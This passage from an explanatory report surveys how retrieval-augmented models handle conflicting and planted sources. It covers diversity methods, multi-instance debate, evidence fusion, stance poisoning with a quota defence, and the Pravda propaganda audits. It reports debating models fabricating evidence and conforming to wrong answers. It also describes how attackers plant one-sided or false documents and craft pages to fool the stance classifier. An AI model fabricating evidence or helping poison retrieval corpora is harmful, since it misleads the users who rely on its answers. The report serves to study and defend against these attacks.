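coverage diversity = number of distinct claims / number of all claims

If ten answers contain 50 claims and 20 remain after the program removes duplicates, the score is 0.4. Another model rates quality from 1 to 5 based on accuracy, evidence, consistency and relevance. Its ratings matched the average human rating almost as well as a single person's did.

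The table gives semantic diversity, coverage diversity and quality, in that order, for two of the eight combinations. Verbalized sampling means prompting the model for ten answers at once, each with an estimated probability.

| Method | GPT-5.1 on IssueBench | GPT-5-mini on Infinity-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate answers, no retrieval | 0.124 / 0.427 / 4.92 | 0.100 / 0.510 / 4.58 |
| Verbalized sampling, no retrieval | 0.312 / 0.773 / 4.80 | 0.417 / 0.822 / 3.60 |
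| Ordinary RAG | 0.126 / 0.403 / 4.75 | 0.106 / 0.467 / 4.44 |
| RAG with all three techniques | 0.141 / 0.450 / 4.79 | 0.110 / 0.466 / 4.46 |
| DIVERGE | 0.293 / 0.751 / 4.85 | 0.269 / 0.818 / 4.34 |

Across all the tests, DIVERGE roughly doubled both kinds of diversity compared with generating separate answers without retrieval, and quality fell by less than 2% on average. Its advantage over the verbalized sampling prompt depends on the model. With that prompt, GPT-5-mini's quality dropped by about one point, but GPT-5.1 produced slightly more variety than with DIVERGE, at almost the same quality. A strong model can apparently list many viewpoints from memory, but without documents to support them.

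The variety in these results is spread over ten answers, but someone who asks a question once reads only one. A search product would have to merge the ten, or use the loop to collect viewpoints and then write a single answer, and the model could lose the variety again in that last step. Ten answers cost about 17.5 cents, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary RAG, and both took around half an hour, mostly because of the web searches.

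A false claim also raises the coverage diversity score as much as a true one. The program recognises duplicates by the similarity of their vectors, so it may count "the closure raised shop sales" and "the closure reduced shop sales" as one claim. A loop that must find a new viewpoint every time will eventually run out of good ones. When Hu and colleagues examined 30 of DIVERGE's low-quality answers, 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and 17% focused on side issues.

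### How far answers follow the balance of arguments

When a model does take a position, the mix of arguments in its prompt strongly influences which one it takes. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models in *MILLSTONE*, using arguments from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website presenting both sides of 107 American controversies. They worded the questions neutrally and required the model to choose one of two positions. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority for one side, or equal numbers for both.

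The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, roughly in proportion to its share of the arguments. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal in 100% of trials when given only arguments for removal, and in 93.3% when these outnumbered the opposing arguments three to one. It opposed removal in 97.2% of trials when given only arguments against, but in 59.4% when these outnumbered the arguments for removal three to one.

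In individual cases, a model's answers can be far out of proportion to the mix of arguments it is given. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the prompt also contained one argument in favour, it opposed the law in only 6.7% of trials. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single dissenting argument moved their answers by more than 50%. A model's starting position may explain some of this, because one argument for a view it already leans towards could be enough to restore that view.

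Retrieval can also lead a model to take sides when it otherwise wouldn't. Claude Opus 4 declined to choose a position on gun control in 83.3% of trials when the prompt contained no arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov found that such refusals disappeared once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A model that is neutral when tested without documents may therefore not stay neutral when given them.

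*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found a more limited effect with simpler material. The experiment used 30 historical, political and religious questions and 132 one-sentence arguments. When five models received arguments for one side, their agreement with that side never fell and usually rose. For direct yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" most of the time on 4 of the 30 without arguments, and on 18 when the prompt listed the arguments in a paragraph. But across the five models, most answers stayed negative or neutral.

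Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, so the models were responding to the content of the arguments and not only to the presence of supporting text. The effect differed in strength between the two studies, possibly because the arguments on ProCon cite sources and go into more detail.

Both studies asked the models to choose a side, and most of the models are now old, so the results don't show how a current model would divide a free-form answer. They do suggest that if a designer gives no instruction about balance, the share of retrieved documents on each side will affect the conclusion. That share may reflect only how much each side has published. A designer who wants the model to follow a rule for allotting space has to give it the rule explicitly, for example as a list of the views to cover and the weight of each.

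### One model instance per document

If all the documents go into one prompt, a view that appears in four of them can crowd out a view that appears in one. MADAM-RAG, a method by Wang and colleagues, who also devised the question about Michael Jordan's birth year, avoids this by having the model read each document separately:

1. The system starts one instance of the model for each document. Each instance sees the question and its own document, and writes an answer with reasons.
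2. Another instance, the aggregator, reads these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each document's instance receives the combined answer and explanation, checks its own answer against them, and keeps or revises it.
4. The aggregator combines the new answers. The process stops when no instance changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In the Michael Jordan example, the instance with the document about the basketball player keeps 1963 and the instance with the document about the professor keeps 1956, because the aggregator has identified them as two different people. The instance with the false year, 1998, cannot justify it when challenged, so the aggregator drops that year.

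To test the method, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Every question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. A question can also come with up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents and up to two false ones. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in retrieved texts with a plausible wrong one, so their style does not distinguish them from accurate documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

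The table shows the percentage of correct responses on RAMDocs and on two collections that each isolate one difficulty. AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions without false documents, and the part of FaithEval used here has questions with one correct answer and contradictory documents. The first number in each cell is the result with all documents in one prompt, and the second is the result with MADAM-RAG.

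| Model | False documents (FaithEval) | Ambiguity (AmbigDocs) | Both (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 / 43.1 | 54.2 / 58.2 | 32.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5 / 57.7 | 41.2 / 52.7 | 20.6 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 / 38.5 | 51.5 / 63.0 | 25.0 / 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG improved every score, but its gains on RAMDocs were small. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on RAMDocs, rose from 32.6% to 34.4%, which is nine more questions out of 500 and could be chance. The combined task is hard because a model that includes more answers to cover the valid ones also includes more false ones.

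Reading the documents separately seems to matter more than the later rounds. On FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B scored 37.8% after one round, before any instance had seen the combined answer, and 43.1% after three. About two-thirds of the 15.8-point gain therefore came from reading the documents one at a time and combining the results once.

Models still lose accuracy when one valid answer has more supporting documents than another. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that had two valid answers and no false documents. They kept one document for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. With all documents in one prompt, accuracy fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. The drop was smaller with MADAM-RAG. False documents reduced accuracy more. When up to three documents with a wrong answer were added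 to two correct ones, accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also became less accurate, but it stayed ahead of the other methods.

Reading documents separately works only if each instance extracts the right claim. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. It beat a single prompt on documents that followed a template, but a simple set of rules extracted everything perfectly from those documents. On more natural text, it did worse than a single prompt. Extraction errors are hard to correct later because MADAM-RAG's aggregator receives only the instances' answers, not the documents.

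Some of the benefit of such systems may also come from doing more work on each question. *ArbGraph* (2026) presents a method for deciding between conflicting pieces of evidence in long answers. It reports that average fact recall with the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 63.5% with ordinary RAG to 83.3% with ArbGraph. But a rival method, MCTS-RAG, reached 79.2%, so most of the improvement did not require ArbGraph's way of handling conflict.

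### Convergence through conformity

MADAM-RAG stops when the answers no longer change, but stable answers may only mean that the instances have copied one another. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each instance then answered again under three conditions: with no new information, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

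Many changes had nothing to do with the other instances. Simply asking the model to reconsider changed 37% of the answers. Among the answers that survived this, 29.3% changed to another instance's answer once the model could see it. These 960 changes went in all directions:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 349 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 316 |
| Right to wrong | 295 |

Debate did not improve the group's decision. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions both after full debate and after each instance had reconsidered alone, but debate used 57% more tokens.

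The number of instances on each side strongly affected the final answer. When Hao and colleagues controlled what the other four instances appeared to have answered, GPT-4o ended with the correct answer 14.0% of the time if one of the four had it, 61.2% if two did, and 89.2% if three did. A valid answer supported by only one document in RAMDocs is in a similar position to a correct answer given by only one other instance, which may help explain why debate doesn't fully protect it.

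A plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In cases chosen because GPT-4o was likely to give way, it adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw the answer alone, and 87.0% when the answer came with convincing but false reasoning. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much less susceptible, but false reasoning still raised its rate from 20.0% to 37.2%. Telling the model to think independently does not adequately fix the problem. When Hao and colleagues tried this in the cases where the model was most likely to change its answer, the instruction tended to suppress helpful changes along with harmful ones, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

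These instances all received the same question and no documents. In MADAM-RAG, each instance has its own document, which should make it less likely to change its answer when others disagree. But every instance receives the same summary from the aggregator, so an error in that summary can affect all of their answers.

The instructions for the debate also matter. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of instructions for pairs of models that had to find errors in other models' responses. Debaters told to reach agreement dropped valid objections and repeated each other, while those told to win fabricated evidence and overstated their case. In one pairing, competitive debate scored 24.9 out of 100 at finding errors, compared with 82.2 for the better of the two models alone.

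The third set of instructions required the debaters to add missing evidence, concede correct points and state their confidence, while a program checked that their quotations matched the text exactly. This approach worked better than the other two. When the two models were about equally good, it scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the stronger model working alone, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly better alone than with a much weaker partner.

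The quotation check would transfer easily to retrieval, although the original task was different. A designer could require each instance to return the exact passage behind its answer, so that the aggregator can compare the evidence as well as the conclusions. The aggregator should also receive the objections that remain after the last round, because it can't report a disagreement that isn't in its input.

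### Turning support into probabilities

*EvidentialRAG* handles disagreement with arithmetic instead of debate. A small model reads each document and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. If there are M candidates and a document's scores add up to E, then

belief in answer j = e_j / (E + M)

ignorance = M / (E + M)

where e_j is the score for answer j. The beliefs and the ignorance add up to 1. An irrelevant document has E = 0, so its ignorance is 1 and it supports nothing.

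The system then combines two documents, a and b, by multiplying their values. The products fall into three groups:

- K, the conflict, is the sum of all products in which a supports one answer and b supports a different one.
- n_j, the support for answer j, is the sum of the products in which both documents support j, or one supports j and the other is ignorant.
- h is the product of the two ignorance values.

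The classical rule, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, discards K and scales up the rest, so two documents that contradict each other can produce a confident result. EvidentialRAG moves a share λ of the conflict into ignorance:

new ignorance = h + λK

new belief in j = (1 − h − λK) × n_j / (sum of all n)

The default λ is 0.6. If the final ignorance is below 0.35, the model answers directly. If it is between 0.35 and 0.65, the model explains that the sources disagree. At 0.65 or above, the model declines to give a definite answer and describes what evidence would be needed.

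In the town bridge example, the two candidates are 1931 and 1936. If a page from the town archive gets an evidence score of 8 for 1931 and a travel site gets 3 for 1936, then K = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the support is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for 1931 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for 1936, and h = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

| | Belief in 1931 | Belief in 1936 | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive page | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Travel site | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
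| Combined, classical rule | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The classical rule gives an ignorance low enough for the system to state 1931 as a fact, while EvidentialRAG's rule gives one just high enough for the system to report the disagreement.

The developers tested the method with Llama 3 models, which are now old. The table shows the percentage results for ambiguous questions from CRAG, a collection of factual questions with web pages. Corrective RAG is a rival system that checks the quality of the retrieved documents.

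| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts explained | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG, classical rule | 45.6 | 31.2 | not reported |
| EvidentialRAG, λ = 0.6 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

Keeping the conflict clearly helped, and the exact share mattered little, since λ = 1 gave almost the same results as 0.6. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often. The evidence for the thresholds is weaker. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced refusals to 28.4% and answers with a bad claim to 32.1%, although one would expect a system that refuses less to make more errors. Designers should set the thresholds using data from the intended use.

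The result also depends on the order of the documents, because the system adds them one at a time. Suppose another page, as strong as the archive's, also gives 1931. If the travel site comes second, the final ignorance is 0.16 and the system answers directly. If the travel site comes last, the ignorance is 0.36 and the system reports a disagreement. EvidentialRAG also calculates the average conflict between pairs of documents, but only as a diagnostic. This average is 0.32 in either order, so a designer could use it as a second test.

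The rule treats all documents as equally reliable, so a designer would have to remove copies and weight the evidence scores by reliability before applying it. It also treats the candidate answers as mutually exclusive, so it would count the birth years of the two Michael Jordans as a conflict. This is one reason to identify the type of disagreement before combining the evidence.

### A worked answer on fasting and diabetes

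Suppose a user asks, "Is fasting good for people with diabetes?" and the system retrieves these six invented documents:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Hospital leaflet | Fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin or sulfonylureas, tablets that make the body release more insulin |
| Small trial | 60 adults with type 2 diabetes, 12 weeks. HbA1c fell by 0.6 percentage points more with fasting than with usual eating. The researchers credit the fasting itself |
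| Large trial | 300 adults with type 2 diabetes, one year. HbA1c fell equally with fasting and with a daily diet of the same number of calories. The researchers credit eating less |
| Health blog | Fasting reverses diabetes. The blog's only evidence is the small trial |
| Clinic guideline, 2015 | People with diabetes should not fast |
| The same clinic's guideline, 2025 | Some patients may fast under supervision |

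A poor answer lists the claims side by side:

> According to one trial, fasting improves blood sugar in people with diabetes. According to another, it makes no difference. A health blog reports that fasting reverses diabetes, while a hospital believes it can be dangerous for people on insulin. One guideline rules out fasting and another allows it. Opinions differ, so speak to your doctor.

A lenient faithfulness check would pass this answer, because every claim has a source, and it includes every view. It still has five faults:

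| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "a hospital believes it can be dangerous" | False balance. The answer turns a settled warning into an opinion and places it after three claims about benefits |
| "one trial … another" | Unexplained contradiction. The reader can't tell that the trials compared fasting with different things |
| "A health blog reports" | Double counting. The blog adds an exaggeration of the small trial, but no evidence |
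| "One guideline … another" | Outdated source. The clinic has replaced the first guideline with the second |
| "Opinions differ" | Hidden ignorance. The answer doesn't tell the reader which points are unknown |

A better answer uses the same documents:

> If you take insulin or a sulfonylurea, fasting can make your blood sugar dangerously low, so it's important to talk to your doctor about your doses before you try it. For type 2 diabetes, fasting can lower blood sugar, but perhaps no more than other ways of eating less. In a 12-week trial with 60 people, fasting lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points more than usual eating did. In a year-long trial with 300 people, fasting did no better than a daily diet with the same number of calories. Both results can be right, because the first trial compared fasting with no diet and the second compared it with another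 diet. The researchers who ran the first trial credit the fasting itself, while those who ran the second credit eating less, which their trial tests more directly. Neither trial included people with type 1 diabetes or lasted longer than a year, so this evidence doesn't show how fasting affects them or how it affects anyone in the long term. The clinic's current guideline, from 2025, allows some patients to fast under supervision.

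This version states the warning as a fact, attributes the disputed explanation to the researchers who hold it, and expresses doubt only about particular points. It leaves out the blog's claim. DIVERGE's loop might well have picked that claim as a missing viewpoint, and Hu and colleagues warn that searching for diverse information on medical questions can expose users to inaccurate claims. If many users had probably read that fasting reverses diabetes, the answer could add a sentence explaining that neither trial showed this.

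To write such an answer, the system should extract the patients, comparison, duration and date along with each claim, not just a "yes" or "no" from each document. With only "yes" and "no" labels, MADAM-RAG's aggregator would treat the trials as contradictory, and EvidentialRAG would count them as conflicting. When the comparison is included, "fasting lowers HbA1c more than usual eating" and "fasting lowers HbA1c no more than another diet" are separate claims that can both be true.

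The explanation for a disagreement needs evidence as well. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for two trials to differ, such as the participants' ages, even if the documents don't mention age. The designer can require a supporting quotation from each trial and have a program check the quotations. If the documents don't contain supporting quotations, the answer should state that the reason for the difference is unknown.

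## Guarding against planted and one-sided material

Reserving places for a view makes it easier for anyone promoting that view to get their documents retrieved. Suppose a system is asked whether a town should close its centre to cars, and it reserves two of its five places for documents that oppose the closure. A company that owns car parks publishes a dozen pages opposing the closure. Under plain relevance ranking, those pages would have to outrank most other pages about the closure. With reserved places, they only have to outrank other opponents' pages, and if few opponents have published anything, the company fills both places.

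Other ways of increasing variety have the same weakness. A loop that searches for missing viewpoints, like DIVERGE's, may find a planted one. A retriever that reproduces the spread of opinion in a collection, as O-RAG does, will do so even if someone has tampered with the collection. Favouring claims that several sources agree on is no safer, because models give extra weight to repeated text and anyone can supply copies. Which defence works depends largely on whether the planted material is true or false.

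### True documents that all take one side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies stance poisoning, in which someone adds true but one-sided documents to a collection to tilt the answers drawn from it. Fact-checking can't catch these documents, and filters for unusual documents may miss them because the planted documents cover the same subjects as the genuine ones.

The test used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as electronic voting and over-the-counter birth control. The collection had more than 50,000 documents, including genuine arguments from the debate website ProCon. For each topic, the researchers planted two to seven short documents, all on the same side. A language model wrote all 588 of the documents used for planting. Two people checked 252 of them and judged that sources supported every claim and that every document clearly took the intended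 side.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question using the top five documents. GPT-5 mini then labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals.

| Planted share of the ProCon documents on a topic | Score with supporting documents planted | Score with opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
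| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Without planted documents, the score was +0.043. If every answer took a side, a score of +0.373 would mean that about 69% of answers were in favour and 31% against. The 18.9% is the planted share of the ProCon documents on each topic. It amounts to 294 documents, less than 0.6% of the whole collection.

Four models from other companies also tilted towards the planted side, though by very different amounts. With opposing documents planted, Gemma-4-31B scored −0.095, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.424. The prompt may have enlarged the effect, because it told the models to answer directly, to use only the documents and not to say that the documents were insufficient. A system that lets the model point out gaps in the evidence might tilt less.

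### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that sits between the retriever and the generator:

1. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group is short, it continues down the ranking to the 50th document.
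3. If places are still empty, it fills them by rank, whatever the stance.
4. An added instruction warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

The system doesn't require anyone to identify the planted documents. The classifier runs locally and labels 20 documents in about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor or one second on an ordinary processor, while writing the answer takes about six seconds.

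The table shows how much each part of the defence contributes.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

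The instruction does little on its own, especially against opposing documents, because it cannot supply arguments that the retriever left out. The quota removes most of the tilt, and when the two are combined, the remaining tilt is too small to distinguish from zero. The full defence also worked on the four other models, although a slight tilt of +0.045 to +0.063 remained when the planted documents were supporting, which Yang and colleagues cannot explain.

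A score near zero does not show that each answer is balanced, because the score is an average over many questions. A system that gave 105 answers entirely in favour and 105 entirely against would also score zero.

The quota does not keep all planted documents out, either. With supporting documents planted at the highest level, an average of 1.18 of the five selected documents were still planted, compared with 1.74 without the defence. The quota limits how many places one side gets, but the attacker may still choose the arguments that represent it. An attacker could also plant weak arguments for the opposite side to take up its places, though the experiments did not test this.

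### Why counting planted documents is misleading

Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with MMR, the selection rule that penalises similarity between documents. No method in this comparison used the added instruction. The first number in each cell is for supporting documents planted at 18.9% and the second is for opposing ones.

| Selection of five documents | Planted documents among the five | Stance score |
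|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked | 1.74 / 1.42 | +0.373 / −0.325 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | 1.27 / 1.15 | +0.330 / −0.234 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 1.05 / 0.90 | +0.197 / −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18 / 0.99 | +0.153 / +0.038 |

MMR let in the fewest planted documents, but when those documents were opposing, it left a clearly larger tilt than the quota did. This can happen because genuine documents also take sides. For example, a set with one planted and three genuine opposing documents is more one-sided than a set with two planted opposing documents and two genuine supporting ones. When the planted documents were supporting, the difference between MMR and the quota could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the quota, which could search the top 50 documents while MMR could search only the top 20.

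The quota depends on its classifier, which labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly. For 64 of the 210 questions with supporting documents planted, at least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label. One of these questions was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two planted documents defended electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier detected the hostile tone but not its target, and labelled both as opposing. They filled both places reserved for opposing documents, so the model received four supporting documents and no opposing ones. The quota had raised the number of planted documents selected from three to four. Someone who knew about the quota could write such documents on purpose, so a classifier for this job needs training examples that support one proposal by attacking another.

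The defence has little cost when nobody has planted anything. GPT-5.4 rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them:

| Measure | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Argument coverage | 3.995 | 4.505 |
| Relevance | 4.719 | 4.876 |
| Support from sources | 4.805 | 4.786 |
| Verifiable accuracy | 4.790 | 4.757 |

Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also scored coverage higher with the defence, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. However, the judge checked accuracy only against the supplied documents, so its accuracy score is closer to a measure of faithfulness to those documents than of factual accuracy.

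### The quota on a settled question

All 210 questions were contested, so the experiments don't show what a fixed quota would do on a settled question. The discussion below is inferred from the rule rather than from experimental results.

Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the retriever returns 50 documents. Of these, 46 report no link, two are neutral, and two, ranked 31st and 44th, claim that there is a link. Plain ranking would leave both out of the top five. Under the quota, the retriever searches down the list until it finds them and gives them two of the five places, so their share of the documents rises from 4% to 40%. The model then writes its answer from a falsely balanced set of documents.

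The added instruction offers some protection, since it asks for a balanced answer only "if the question is genuinely contested". A model that learned about vaccines in training may recognise that the vaccine question isn't contested. But it has no such knowledge of a dispute over a company's accounts or an obscure medicine, so it must rely on the documents alone.

The quota, which guards against true but one-sided material, would also make false documents easier to plant. A false page would only have to reach the top 50 instead of the top five, provided that few other pages support the same position.

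Restricting the quota to claims that a classifier identifies as contested is an incomplete remedy, because the classifier usually relies on the retrieved documents, and planted ones can make a settled claim look contested. Khatri and colleagues found that even a recent model often fails to recognise inserted misinformation. It would be safer to use sources that outsiders can't edit, such as current medical guidelines, to judge whether a claim is settled, and to review those judgements as evidence changes.

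A designer could set a maximum instead of a minimum, for example one document per owner or original source. This limit would stop the car park company from filling two places under one name, and it wouldn't guarantee a place to every claim. But the limit depends on recognising common ownership, which an attacker will try to hide.

### One false document against indirect evidence

The system has to reject false material instead of balancing it against other sources. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether research agents, which plan and run their own searches, can do this. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, but the agent can work out that it is Brindle Components from a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records, or from a second set of records.

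The researchers ran every task twice. The second time, they kept all the true records in the collection and added one false but ordinary-looking document, in this case a short trade review naming a different supplier. The last column of the table shows how often a model that was right the first time switched to the false document's answer.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
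|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one relevant true record in every run, so a complete failure of retrieval can't explain the result. But it stopped searching sooner when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it collected a full set of records in 16 runs instead of 45. In a few runs that the researchers read closely, it gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved records that refuted it.

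A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how early stopping can ruin an otherwise perfect agent. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes m steps, and that after seeing the claim, the agent has a probability s of stopping before each step. If it stops early, it gives the false answer. It therefore does so with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67%, even if the agent makes no errors when it finishes the job. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops by choice.

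The researchers then changed the conditions for GPT-5.4, using a single run in which it got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false document present:

| Change | Tasks correct |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Two instructions to check summaries against records | 67 and 64 |
| True report that states the answer replaces one set of records | 63 |
| All the records placed in the prompt, with no searching | 91 |
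| False claim appears in an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| False claim appears in an official audit report | 12 |

The model can use the records when it has them all, so the designer's main task is to stop it from accepting the first direct answer. The two specific instructions worked best, but the researchers wrote them for this kind of attack, so they might help less against a false document in another form. The forum post was also worded more hesitantly than the trade review, so the difference in source may not explain the whole improvement.

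These tasks are deliberately hard. The drop would probably be much smaller on a well-covered subject, where many true pages state the answer directly. The results apply best to subjects where only a false page answers the question outright.

### The Pravda network

Such subjects are central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. Pravda, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, the misinformation-tracking company they work for, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims and found that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the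 network was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this explanation. In April 2025, the researchers ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all of these citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered.

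The study therefore blames data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that searches return unreliable pages. The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

The 34 answers with Pravda citations show how a variety of sources can mislead readers. Four used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda sites among "conflicting reports", which treated an invented claim as one side of a disagreement.

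The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Reputable newspapers rarely report on events that never happened, so anyone who invents one creates a data void and fills it at the same time. The legal and policy site Lawfare describes how a false story spread across fringe websites can take over such a gap. The Harvard study acknowledges that people may create data voids artificially. Its evidence gives good reason to doubt that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers on widely covered subjects, but it can't establish what the network's owners intend.

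Neither audit examined training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, contains material from Pravda and other state-linked sources. A major open model could in some cases reproduce such content almost word for word. The material therefore reached a model, and a designer can't delete it from there as they could delete a planted page from an index. This finding doesn't show how often the material affects answers.

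### Later audits

Later audits produced very different figures, largely because they used different questions and counted different things. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested 300 queries in five languages and counted any appearance of Russian state-attributed content. Such content appeared in almost a quarter of answers to queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

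The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models on claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects it chose because they had little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
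|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeated in 33% of answers |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Broad and narrow false claims | Supported in 5% of answers |
| ISD | Neutral and slanted queries | Russian state-attributed content in 18% of answers |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one organisation | Supported in about 17%, used without naming the origin in 31%, refuted in 52% |
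| GDI | False or contested claims in data voids | Repeated in 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) of answers |

GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. These shares are much closer to the other audits' results.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports more favourable results. When tested on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, popular chatbots mostly debunked the claims and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

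A model that resists propaganda without web search may still repeat it when it can search. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Claude models took six of the top ten places in an Estonian test without web search. But Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, repeated most of the claims in GDI's test. The questions and the exact models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

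One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media reported that it had, but according to GDI, it had not. Mistral gave eight different answers in eight attempts. It stated the capture as fact in some and found no evidence for it in at least one. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation.

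Claude's answer is a good model for a data void because Claude treats the lack of other coverage as information and tells the reader about it. A stance quota would not help, because if there are no opposing documents, the system would fill the reserved places with more documents from the same side. Before writing, the system should trace each report to its origin. If they all come from one interested party, it should say so and not describe the claim as confirmed or as disputed between two sides.

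GDI also tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Excluding known propaganda sites evidently does not keep out their stories, perhaps because sites that were not on the list carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

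### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

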